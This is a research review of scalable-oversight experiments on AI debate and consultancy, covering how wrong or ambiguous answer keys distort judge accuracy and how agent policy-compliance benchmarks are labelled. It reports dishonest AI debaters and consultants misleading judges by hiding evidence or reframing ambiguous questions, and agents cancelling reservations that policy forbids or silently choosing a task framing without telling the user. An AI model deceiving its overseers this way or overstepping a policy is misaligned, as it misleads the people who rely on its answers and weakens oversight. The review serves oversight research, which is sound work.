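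Several people judged each question under each protocol, so individual mistakes can be separated from problems with the question. When Khan and colleagues combined four to eight judgments per question, giving confident judges more weight, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This means the combined verdict differed from the answer key on one or two of the 47 questions.

The combined verdict should also disagree with any wrong answer key, so at most one or two of the 47 keys are likely to be wrong. If every judge disagreed with those keys, they would account for 2% to 4% of all verdicts. Judges disagreed with the key in 12% of debates, so wrong keys can explain about a sixth to a third of the errors. Other judges usually got the remaining questions right, so those questions were answerable.

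The judges' confidence supports this estimate. In debates without interaction, judges were at least 75% sure in 65% of cases, and they were right in 94% of those. Confident mistakes therefore made up about 4% of all verdicts. A wrong answer key should produce confident mistakes whenever the evidence for the true answer is clear, so it is unlikely that more than two keys were wrong.

Pooling is less informative about toss-ups, because the combined verdict will still match the key on about half of them. Suppose eight of the 47 questions were toss-ups. The combined verdict would have a 14% chance of disagreeing with the key on two or fewer of them. Individual judges would disagree with the key half the time on these questions, which would account for about two-thirds of all the errors in debates. Eight is a lot for a set of questions that every validator answered the same way and rated as clear,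 but it can't be ruled out from the pooled votes alone.

They do suggest that the ceiling was higher than the 89% that Khan and colleagues used as a lower bound for expert readers. If the ceiling was 89%, debate recovered 97% of the gap between unaided judges and experts. If it was 95%, debate recovered 80% of the gap, and if it was 98%, 74%. A group of people who had not read the story should be able to beat the real ceiling only by luck or by guessing the writer's intention.

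### Answers that the story only implies

Khan and colleagues read all 161 mistaken judgments, along with the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories. They could give each mistake several tags, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%. The table shows the most common causes and the cause most likely to involve ambiguity.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of debate errors | Share of consultancy errors |
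|---|---|---|
| Honest expert chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 26% | Not applicable |
| Quotations could not easily show the answer | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread or overlooked evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Correct answer was only implicit | 14% | 4% |
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 0% | 74% |
| Judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 0% | 14% |

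There was no tag for bad questions. The closest was "correct answer is implicit", which means a reader had to make a large inference or guess beyond the text. The percentages fit a total of 57 debate errors, eight of them with this tag. Those eight are about 2% of all debate verdicts, compared with about 1% in consultancies.

Some of those eight questions were probably ambiguous, because two careful readers can fill a gap in a story differently. Others may have been clear to anyone who had read the whole story, even though no single sentence stated the answer. The validators had all chosen the keyed answers and rated the questions as clear, so the second explanation is more likely than it would be in an unfiltered dataset. Eight is a fair upper limit for the number of questions with this kind of ambiguity, unless the researchers missed some.

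Some questions have a clear answer but are hard to settle with quotations. In one story from the two-turn experiment, an alien ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. In the keyed answer it is taking them to its masters, and in the distractor it is taking them to bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. The writer defending the distractor argued that anyone who wants captives delivered unharmed is probably a bounty hunter. A reader of the full story can easily reject this, but a judge who sees only extracts has to trust someone. If the judge chooses the distractor, the error comes from the protocol, which failed to convey something the expert knew, rather than from the question.

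Both error analyses covered only the verdicts marked wrong, so they could not find cases like the Red and Green doctors.

### Which failures survive

The clearest failure that bad questions don't explain is consultancy with a skilled, dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time. They tagged only one of about 25 consultancy errors as a bad question. The most common cause in both studies was hidden evidence, and better labels would not have shown the judge the missing passages.

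Most of the debate errors remain as well, but many of them might be fixable. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of mistaken verdicts, and Khan and colleagues blamed poor quotations for 67%. If these are the debater's faults, training should reduce them. Arnesen and colleagues found that training raised the judge's accuracy by four points on the same questions and answer keys, so the improvement can't have come from cleaner labels. But it was small, and a better dishonest debater might eventually cancel it out.

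AI judges are the clearest case where faulty questions don't explain most of the errors. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time when it judged debates without seeing the story, and 92.5% when it could read the story. Even if faulty questions caused every mistake it made when it could read the story, they would explain less than a third of its errors in debates. Asking the model several times and taking the majority verdict reduced its errors by only 19%, so it mostly repeated the same mistakes. Anyone who applied the reasoning from the human votes to this judge would have blamed many sound questions.

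## Debates over claims with no source text to settle them

A researcher who doubts the answer key to a QuALITY question can check it against the story. Claims about science or public health have no source text that settles them, so someone has to write the key based on their own reading of the evidence, and an equally informed person may read the same evidence differently.

### The writer's meaning and the user's purpose

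The answer to "Can scientists print human organs?" depends on what the person asking means. Laboratories have printed living tissue and small models of organs. The useful answer is no for a patient waiting for a kidney, who wants to know whether a surgeon could transplant a printed one. It is closer to yes for a student writing about tissue engineering, who may be happy to count a printed patch of tissue.

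Michael and colleagues asked judges only to predict the answer key. They point out that the right answer to a real user's ambiguous question depends on that user's circumstances, values and reasons for asking. Debaters could learn these from a user profile, infer them from the user's comments, or ask. Asking might require a new protocol, because debaters in most experiments must defend an assigned answer from the start.

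It would also give a dishonest debater another way to win. A debater that can't refute its opponent might persuade the user to frame the question differently. For example, someone selling shares in a bioprinting company would like investors to count tissue samples as "organs". Michael and colleagues warn that debaters could lead a judge into a framing whose answer goes against the judge's interests. An answer key would not expose this, because the verdict could be correct under the framing the judge accepted.

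Predicting the answer key also differs from rewarding honesty. The original debate proposal had judges penalise any exposed lie as heavily as possible. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters make mistakes. In at least one debate, though, the person defending the answer in the key lied on purpose. A judge following the original rule should have voted against that debater, and the experimenters would have recorded the vote as an error.

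### A hundred pairs of claims about technology

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten topics, including bioprinting, supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true general claim and a false one, such as that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then wrote ten pairs of specific statements per topic, 100 in all. They took the true statements from sources they considered reliable, such as NASA, and wrote false ones of similar length and detail to fit the false general claim. No specialist in the subjects checked the pairs.

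Some of the keys are hard to dispute. In one pair, a European fusion experiment either released a record 59 megajoules of energy or never produced any plasma. Other pairs are less clear-cut, such as one about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The keyed statement is that the United States banned such flights and so constrained the existing market, while its rival is that the government supported exploratory research but changed its priorities after concluding that the idea was not viable.

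A well-read judge could defend either answer. The ban dates from 1973 and covered flights over US territory, but Concorde only entered commercial service in 1976, so how much of a market existed is debatable. The government had also paid for much of Boeing's work on a supersonic airliner before Congress ended the funding in 1971.

The researchers tried to control this kind of ambiguity by requiring each debater to argue consistently from its assigned general claim. They worried that AI models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit loose wording and end up defending the same position in different words. Under this rule, the debater for the research statement had to deny that supersonic airliners worked, and argued that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". It could not use the better defence that the government funded an airliner and then gave up on it.

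The rule protects the answer key by requiring the debater to add a plainly false claim to a statement that may otherwise be defensible. But it also makes that debater's position harder to defend, so people might judge less accurately in debates without the rule.

### What the human judges gained

In the main human experiment, 92 people each read one debate. The number choosing the keyed statement rose from 38 (41.3%) before the debate to 53 (57.6%) after it. Nineteen people switched to the keyed statement and four switched away, a significant change (p = .028). Among 80 people who took part in a consultancy instead, the number went from 41 to 39.

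Contested pairs are unlikely to have produced this gain. If six of the 100 pairs were contested, they would have come up in only five or six of the 92 sessions, but the net gain was 15.

The low starting point is a bigger complication. If the debates had left everyone so undecided that they guessed at random, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The researchers grouped participants by which general claim they believed at the start. Those who believed the false one improved from 20% to 44%, which might have happened just because they lost confidence in it. Those who believed the true one improved from 62% to 70%. They moved away from 50%, as one would expect if they learned something, but the net change was four people. The debates clearly weakened false beliefs, but there is less evidence that they led people to the right answer.

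### Twelve lost verdicts

The results for AI judges were mixed. Among models not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068 after correction for multiple tests).

Claude Sonnet 4 judged 190 debates. It switched away from the keyed statement in 17 and to it in five, so its number of correct verdicts fell from 162 to 150. Each pair appeared twice, once with the arguments in each order, so one contested pair can reduce the number of correct verdicts by two. Six contested pairs out of 100 could therefore account for the entire fall.

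Even fewer contested pairs would change the statistics. Before the correction for multiple tests, 17 losses against five gains gives a p-value of about .017. If two of the pairs were contested and each accounted for two of the losses, removing them would leave 13 losses against five gains and raise the p-value to about .10.

Claude Sonnet 4's own judgment is a more likely cause of its results than six contested pairs, although six would not be surprising in a set that no specialist had checked. GPT-5.2 abandoned the keyed statement in only two of 198 debates, and Gemini 3 Flash never did. If the debates had made six pairs look evenly balanced, each of these models should have abandoned it about six times.

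In all ten topics, however, the true general claim is the optimistic one, that scientists have built the machine, taken the picture or found the planet. A judge with this information can often identify which specific statement the researchers meant to be true, even if the other is defensible. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash may simply have been better at identifying the intended answer.

### Claims that divide the public

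The technology topics were chosen to be obscure so that few people would have strong views about them. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, which many people have strong views about. They tested 121 claims on 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

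The answer keys came from an earlier dataset, *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023), which was built from news passages that cited scientific papers. Graduate students wrote or selected a claim from each passage and recorded whether the cited paper's abstract supported it. They made the false claims by altering supported ones, for example changing a claim that cloth masks protect much less than medical masks to say that they protect equally well. Other annotators and the researchers reviewed the work, but Wang and colleagues did not calculate an agreement score, because annotators had written their own claims.

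A claim counts as "true" in this dataset if a particular abstract supports it, though another paper might contradict it. One claim is that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and the answer could easily depend on whom a study tested and when. Rahman and colleagues removed vague or outdated claims using GPT-4o and then their own review, which should have helped. But this screening focused on whether claims suited the experiment, and a clear, checkable claim can still be labeled incorrectly.

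A wrong key could also have influenced the debates. Rahman and colleagues gave the AI experts web pages to cite, looking for factual sources for the version the key marked true and misinformation for the other. If the key was wrong, the debater with the right answer would have had the less trustworthy sources. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* does something similar in its GPQA task, where debaters quote from an expert's explanation of the keyed answer. In both cases, judges will tend to agree with a wrong key because the evidence was chosen to fit it. The usual correction for label noise would not work here because it assumes that judges find the truth equally often whether or not the key is right.

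Rahman and colleagues scored mainstream and skeptical judges against the same answer key and counted a skeptic's move towards the keyed answer as progress towards the truth. The score doesn't distinguish a skeptic who was convinced from one who guessed what most scientists would say.

Skeptics scored only slightly below mainstream judges under this system. Before the debates, they matched the key 62.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for mainstream judges. Afterwards the figures were 69.0% and 71.1%. People's general views on the pandemic apparently had little to do with their answers to these specific claims. A subject can divide the public even when informed people don't dispute the answer keys.

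Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. The main reason for caution about this gap is how the debate judges were chosen, not the keys. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges' initial answers were only about two points more accurate, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

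### Answers that a program can check

Programming problems and logic puzzles avoid most of these difficulties. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, and a visual puzzle answer does if every square matches a hidden grid.

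These labels can also be wrong, since a faulty program may pass if the tests miss its bug. A judge who rejects that program because the critic found the bug is then marked wrong for a correct verdict. To reduce such errors, the researchers used CodeContests+, a set of programming problems with improved tests.

| Task | What makes an answer correct | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | It matches a hidden grid | The examples may also fit another rule |
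| Generated logic puzzles | It follows from the stated facts | The program that writes the puzzles may have a bug |
| Programming problems | It passes the tests | The tests may miss a mistake |
| Questions about common misconceptions | The question writer chose it | The question may have a second reading |
| COVID-19 claims | One paper's abstract supports it | Other papers may disagree |
| Technology claims | The researchers found it in a reliable source | The rival statement may also be defensible |

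Three of five pairs of models did better with a critic than with consultancy. Their macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, rose by 7 to 16 points. The other two pairs showed no benefit. The researchers' explanation, based on the transcripts and scores, is that the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and that the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Faulty tests are an unlikely explanation, because both pairs worked on the same 976 programming problems as a pair that improved by 14 points.

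*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* allows a more direct comparison of clean and loose labels. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. Twelve were about computer-generated logic puzzles, and none of those errors involved an ambiguous question. The judge had reasoned badly in 11 of them, and the honest debater had argued badly in the other. The remaining 12 debates used questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had interpreted it to suit its own answer.

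With only twelve errors, the true share on TruthfulQA could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The difference between the two tasks is still large, and it shows that debaters promote second readings that a judge working alone might never have considered.

The same researchers found that, without hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse. Ambiguity may have contributed to these results, but only one of the five text-only tasks came from TruthfulQA. Judges also made errors on logic puzzles, so they can fail even when the question is clear.

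### Whether to test on contested claims

The case for using contested claims is that people need the most help with them, whereas they can check whether a program passes its tests without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* begins with the observation that AI has progressed more slowly in areas such as creative writing and experiment design, where training depends on ratings by people or models. The researchers say it is still only a hypothesis that their findings carry over to those areas. Michael and colleagues similarly caution that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions.

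Selecting only questions with clear answers would exclude many of these subjects. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, for instance, leaves out the business ethics questions in MMLU because they lack clear right and wrong answers. Selecting this way would also protect judges from a tactic real debaters could use. The dishonest debaters on TruthfulQA won by reinterpreting ambiguous questions, which they could hardly have done with a formal logic puzzle.

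The argument against using contested claims is that nobody can tell why a judge failed on one. The judge may have fallen for a trick, found a second valid reading or disagreed with an incorrect answer key. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* adds that the subjects on which people have the strongest beliefs often have no objective answer. A debate can change those beliefs without improving anyone's judgment, so it may not provide a better signal for training honest models.

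The objection is convincing when the goal is to measure accuracy. A failure on a clear programming problem is much better evidence against a protocol than a failure on a disputed claim about public health. But success on programming problems is weak evidence that judges can resist a debater who exploits ambiguity, so researchers need to test that ability separately.

Experimenters could detect an oversight failure on the question about printed organs without relying on a contested answer key or deciding what "organ" means in the original wording. They could write two clear versions of the question, one about organs ready for transplant and one that explicitly includes small pieces of tissue. A judge should answer no to the first and yes to the second. If a debater can get the same answer to both, the judge has lost track of the question.

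### What to measure without a key

When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can still measure persuasion. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the only earlier debate experiment on subjective questions did this by comparing how persuasive AI debaters were relative to their own prior beliefs. A common way to express persuasiveness is an Elo rating, which comes from chess. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* calculates the expected share of debates that debater i wins against debater j as

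1 / (1 + 10^((E_j − E_i)/500))

where E_i and E_j are their ratings. A debater rated 100 points higher should win about 61% of the time. These ratings need only the judge's choices, not a key. But winning is not the same as being right. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, while on other text tasks there was much less difference.

Researchers can also measure how often judges change their answers. Rahman and colleagues found that judges did so in 24% to 28% of debates and 35% to 38% of consultancies, depending on their prior beliefs. Without an answer key, the lower rate in debates could mean that debate helped judges keep correct answers or that it stopped them from correcting wrong ones.

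Agreement between judges has a similar weakness. A human and an AI judge who saw the same material agreed 68% of the time after debate and 52% after consultancy, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. If the claims had definite answers, at least one judge must often have been wrong after consultancy, which makes consultancy look unreliable. The higher agreement after debate is harder to interpret, because both judges might have believed the same misleading argument.

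Consistency is more useful for detecting failures. When Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, judged debates about the technology claims, it chose the keyed statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first and 27.3% when it came second. The arguments were the same in both versions, so the verdict must have depended on their order for at least 40% of the claims. Disputes about the keys could not explain that. Researchers could run this check on political or ethical questions too, though passing it would prove little, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

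None of these measures shows whether an answer was useful to the person who asked. To find out, researchers could have users write down why they are asking before the debate begins. A reviewer could then compare the verdict with that purpose and notice if a debater had persuaded the patient waiting for a kidney to settle for an answer about tissue samples.

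## Labels for reasoning errors and for agents' actions

A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a proof goes wrong in step seven, but a judge rejects it because step three, which is correct, looks odd. If the dataset records only whether each proof is sound, the judge gets full credit. The weakness shows up only when the judge later rejects a sound proof because a correct step looks odd.

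To catch this, researchers need to know where the reasoning fails. Recchia and colleagues built *FindTheFlaws* partly for this purpose. They point out that judges could become less accurate on harder questions because the debates are harder to follow, or because debaters on both sides, including the one defending the truth, have turned to bad arguments. Accuracy and win rates look the same in both cases, but with a list of the genuine flaws, a researcher can check whether the honest debater pointed to one of them.

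### Where the annotated errors come from

*FindTheFlaws* has five parts. Some of the errors are ones that language models made by themselves, and others are ones that somebody planted.

| Dataset | Source of the flawed reasoning | Who checked it | Questions dropped or tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mostly mathematics and science) | GPT-4 corrupted an expert's solution | The researchers | 92 of 187 |
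| GPQA Diamond Plus | GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong option, which specialists usually revised | 20 specialists | 7 of 198 |
| Adversarial MedQA (medical exams) | GPT-4's own answers | Two clinicians per question | 97 of 319 |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 planted bugs and argued about whether programs worked | Two programmers per program | 15 of 648 |
| CELS (law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers | Two or three specialists per sentence | 20 of 113 |

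For TheoremQA, GPT-4 rewrote each solution to include a mistake and identified the step containing it. The researchers checked every case by hand and dropped questions where the original data was wrong, the explanation lacked enough detail to verify, or the planted error made no sense. In four of the remaining 95 questions, the corrupted solution still reached the right answer.

Even a planted error can be hard to locate. Recchia and colleagues gave a language model the correct and flawed versions of each solution and asked it to find the first error. Its answers agreed with those of the people who had prepared the solutions 93% of the time on TheoremQA but only 74% on GPQA, although the GPQA specialists had instructions to leave one clear first error.

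In CELS, reviewers marked each sentence that seemed untrue, illogical or misleading. A sentence was labelled "ambiguous" if only one reviewer objected to it, as happened with 890 of 4,843 sentences (18%). The label only means that the reviewers disagreed. In the surgery arguments, at least one reviewer objected to 1,077 sentences and both objected to 598. Some of the disputed sentences must contain errors that one reviewer missed. Recchia and colleagues leave these sentences out of the scoring, which is fair to the models under test but probably also removes many of the subtlest errors, which an overseer most needs help with.

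The Lojban reviewers also disagreed about whole questions. One rejected 18 questions because both answers broke a rule about sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking this rule makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were clearly better anyway. The researchers kept the questions and tagged them "inferior" so that others could decide whether to use them.

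A single tag can cover different problems. Recchia and colleagues describe "reliable" items as ones experts have verified to be unambiguous, but they marked the 97 medical questions as unreliable only because neither clinician had chosen the keyed answer. The clinicians may have chosen other answers because the question was hard, because the key was wrong, or because British and American practice differ, since most of them worked in Britain and the exam is American.

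GPT-4 had disagreed with the key on 255 of the 319 questions, and 95 of these were labeled unreliable. It had agreed with the key on the other 64, and only two of those were labeled unreliable. Wrong keys would produce this pattern, but so would deference to GPT-4, which one clinician seems to have shown. The share of questions labeled unreliable fell from 37% to 25% after the warning about the model's poor results.

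In the programming problems, GPT-4 wrote an argument for the correct verdict on each of the 648 programs, and the programmers found flaws in 323 of those arguments. They also struggled to describe flaws consistently. A programmer's description matched the recorded one 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong verdict, and 26% of the time when it reached the right verdict but misidentified the bug.

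### The first false step

Yeadon and colleagues, most of them physicists at Durham University, labeled naturally occurring errors. From the physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, they kept the 99 text-only questions that had an exact answer and required several steps of reasoning. These included the 16 with wrong or unphysical answer keys.

The researchers used nine of the 99 questions for a pilot and dropped another 11 while labeling the rest. Some of the 11 were self-contradictory. Three described imaginary universes too vaguely to determine an answer, and others, including the fatigue question, had several defensible answers. The researchers also corrected the answer key for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. In total, 25 of the 90 questions in the main study (28%) had to be removed or given a corrected answer.

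Three language models then solved each question in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions. For each solution, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and which step contained the first false statement. They labeled the first false step rather than the most damaging one because deciding which error caused a wrong answer requires a second, less reliable judgment. For example, if a solution gives a wrong height in step two, and an unrelated error in step seven produces the wrong final answer, the label is step two.

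In the pilot, six annotators independently labeled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on which step contained the first error. Accepting a neighbouring step as a match raised the last figure to 64.3%. Much of the disagreement was about exploration, where a solution tries one approach and abandons it when it fails. The pilot led to a rule that trying an unsuccessful approach is not an error, but making a false statement along the way is. Some of the low agreement therefore came from instructions that didn't cover this case.

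For the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the solutions. One language model labeled all 237 and defended its labels against a second model's objections, so part of the answer key came from a debate between models. The physicists and the models agreed on the final answer for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labeled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. Yeadon settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

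The most interesting cases for oversight are the 24 solutions with a right answer and an error in the reasoning, because a judge who checks only the answer will pass all of them. Their labels are also the weakest, since Yeadon personally decided 16 of them. Most of the errors did little harm. Eight were in abandoned or repaired attempts, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips too small to affect the answer. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their conclusion. For one of these, part of the question asked whether the frequency of a violin resonance rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model's argument was instead that the loudness of the resonance falls. The frequency falls too, so the answer was right by luck.

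Uncertain labels also lower the scores of anyone tested against them. Without access to the answer key, eight language model judges found the exact first error in 26% of the flawed solutions. On the 19 solutions where the physicists, the models and the final label had all named the same step, the judges found it 38% of the time. Those errors may be more obvious, but some of the judges' apparent misses were probably defensible choices.

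### What a wrong key does to a judge

Experimenters often give the judge the correct answer and ask it to check the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues examined what this measures. When they supplied the right answer and described it as "known correct", the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 64% to 80%. The judges flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with a wrong final answer, but 8 points fewer of the 24 solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning, a drop that could be chance. A program that ignored the reasoning and compared each final answer with the correct one would have scored 89% without finding any of those 24 errors.

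For each of 50 sound solutions, the researchers then gave seven of the judges another model's wrong answer to the same question, again labeled "known correct". The share of solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the judge blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where the physicists and the researchers had found nothing wrong.

Conversely, judges missed more errors when they were given a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the "known correct" one. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases a judge had earlier found the exact error unaided, but in 98 of these it now passed the solution. Being a stronger judge didn't help, as Claude Fable 5, the best of them unaided, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%.

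Relying on a certified answer is reasonable if certified answers are usually right, but this answer key contained 14 errors. If Yeadon and colleagues had left those errors in place, and they had misled the judges as much as the planted ones did, the judges would have flagged about ten percentage points more of the sound solutions (a 58-point increase on 18% of the questions).

The scores would not have revealed the problem either. Experimenters scoring with the same key would class those solutions as flawed, so a judge who invented an error in one would get credit for finding it. A detailed objection to a particular step is therefore weak evidence of a real error if whoever raised it had already seen the key. This includes human annotators, if they defer to a key as the judges do.

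Wrong intermediate answers can do similar damage. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) studied 69 bankruptcy problems in which a model has to work out how much property creditors can take. The benchmark supplied some intermediate amounts as already solved. Haiku 5.5 answered 50 problems correctly with those amounts, 68 after Xiao and Cai recalculated them, and all 69 when they were left out. Two other models were barely affected.

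One precaution is to have the judge commit to an opinion before seeing the key. In the Durham study, judges who did this and then revised their verdicts located 42% of the first errors exactly, compared with 38% when they had the key from the start. The difference is small, but the procedure also leaves a record of the judge's opinion before the key could influence it.

### Did the agent follow the policy?

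An AI agent uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by changing a customer's booking. Labels for agents often record whether an action followed the instructions or the company's policy, which people find hard to agree on.

For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) recorded 2,160 simulated conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers under a written policy. Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 of them. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. In the first round, they agreed about the request in 84% of the conversations, the database in 75% and the policy in 65%.

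They then met and decided to judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation. After they independently relabeled everything, agreement on policy compliance rose to 74%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.32 to 0.31 because both now labeled more conversations compliant. The decision also changed what the label measures, since an agent that breaks a rule but repairs the damage before the customer leaves now counts as compliant. That suits a company that cares about correct records, but someone who wants to know whether agents break rules would miss many violations.

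After this, 80 of the 360 labels were still in dispute, and the two annotators settled them by discussion. Im tested whether these labels mattered by removing them and comparing four automatic evaluators again. The ranking stayed the same for requests and database changes but changed for policy compliance. The compliance ranking was already unreliable, because the evaluators matched the human labels on only 60% to 67% of conversations, while a program that always answered "compliant" would have matched on 69%. Im draws no conclusion about which evaluator is best at judging compliance.

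Some failures in the same data are beyond dispute. In one conversation, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel, and the agent cancels it. The annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes of this kind. GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model judging the conversations, approved all 11, even when given the policy. Counting only the labels that had never been disputed, it approved ten out of ten, so unclear labels can't explain its errors. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, approved six of the 11 without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also rejected 40 of the 55 conversations in which the annotators had found nothing wrong.

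Other failures depend on a rule that the annotators added only after the conversations had ended. In seven conversations, the customer confirmed a change and then left the chat before the agent had made it. While settling their own disagreements, the annotators decided that an agent must still carry out a confirmed request, so they marked all seven as wrong decisions. The rule is sensible, but an agent that stopped when the customer left had not violated any clear instruction.

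A checker can also report a violation that didn't happen because it was shown only part of the record. Im tested a safeguard that had to approve each change to the database. It rejected one legitimate order change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the order's status. The status was in the record, about 950 characters into a message, but the software had given the safeguard only the first 800. Im found a similar fault in the material prepared for the human annotators and fixed it before they began.

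### Tasks with two valid framings

*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately unclear instructions to test whether agents notice that a task has more than one valid framing. It pairs each of 112 data-science tasks with an ambiguous twin. In 51 of the twins, the agent can't tell which column of a table it should predict. For example, one task originally asked for the number of bicycles rented. In its twin, that column is called "val_1", next to a decoy called "val_2", and the instructions just say to predict the value. The other 61 twins don't say how the predictions will be scored.

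Reviewers accepted a twin only if it passed four checks. At least two framings had to be reasonable, and they had to stay reasonable given the data as well as the instructions. The choice between them had to matter, and the rest of the task had to be intact. For the tasks with two columns, the researchers also tried six methods of guessing which column was intended from the available material, including asking strong language models. The methods were right between 49% and 63% of the time, and none was reliably better than chance. This is much better evidence of ambiguity than a vote, because it suggests that the material doesn't contain the information needed to identify the intended column.

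The benchmark still scores one column as correct, but Stoisser and colleagues describe this as a scoring convention, not the only right reading. Five agents chose a different target in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. Those figures alone are weak evidence about the agents' judgment, since tossing a coin between the two columns would give 50%. The agents' error was failing to disclose the choice. At most 4% of their final answers mentioned it in a way that would have let the user overrule it.

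When agents could ask one question before starting, they chose the wrong target only 2% to 24% of the time. They had more trouble judging when to ask. Under instructions that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question on 94% of the tasks with an unclear target and on none of the clear ones, while GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule.

Each ambiguous task also has a clear version, so the dataset can treat asking for clarification as correct in the first and unnecessary in the second, without deciding which framing was right. But the ambiguities are artificial. Few real users name a column "val_1", and a vague office request usually comes with some context.

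### When the rule is at fault

Xiao and Cai audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written policies, and many of the faults they found did not come from unclear rules. The instructions for one tax form said to enter zero if a subtotal was negative, but the program that produced the answer keys skipped this step, which made 27 of 300 keys wrong. One grader deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million, and it also couldn't accept a correct answer of zero. After Xiao and Cai repaired that grader, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

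Some graders gave too much credit. In one office task, the agent has to tell three managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budgets will cover it. The grader gave full marks to replies that stated the right costs but got every budget decision wrong.

The airline problems in RuleArena, a benchmark of rule-based calculations, contain an unclear rule. Some passengers get free allowances for some of their bags, but the policy doesn't say which ones. In one case, the trip costs $1,019 if the allowances cover the second and third items and $949 if they cover the second and fifth, because the fifth is heavy. The answer key uses the cheaper arrangement. An agent that charges $1,019 has been unhelpful to the customer but has not broken any written rule.

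Other policies leave the decision open on purpose. In SOP-Bench, a set of tasks based on company procedures, the default for a medium-risk account is suspension, but the investigator may issue a warning instead. The recorded answer is suspension for 50 such accounts and a warning for 39. An agent that always follows the default will be marked wrong on those 39 accounts, even though the policy allows suspension.

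The cause of contradictory labels can be hard to determine. PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether an agent's recorded actions broke a policy, contains 279 groups of identical inputs with opposite labels. In its stricter test set, a judge that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, or only about half a percent. Somebody may have made a mistake, or the summaries may have left out a detail that distinguished the original cases. Because the labels don't distinguish these explanations, Xiao and Cai don't propose replacement labels.

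An agent's supposed violation comes from an unclear rule if a careful reader, seeing everything the agent could see, can defend a reading of the policy that allows the action. A reviewer can test this much as they would test an ambiguous exam question, by writing out each reading as an explicit rule and judging the same action under each. The forbidden cancellation is wrong under any reading, but the $1,019 charge is wrong under "apply the allowances so that the customer pays least" and acceptable under "apply the allowances in the order listed".

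When a rule is unclear, going ahead without asking may itself be a failure if the agent could have asked and the action was hard to undo. A dataset should record that failure separately, as *Ambig-DS* does.

| What the reviewers find | Example | What the dataset can record |
|---|---|---|
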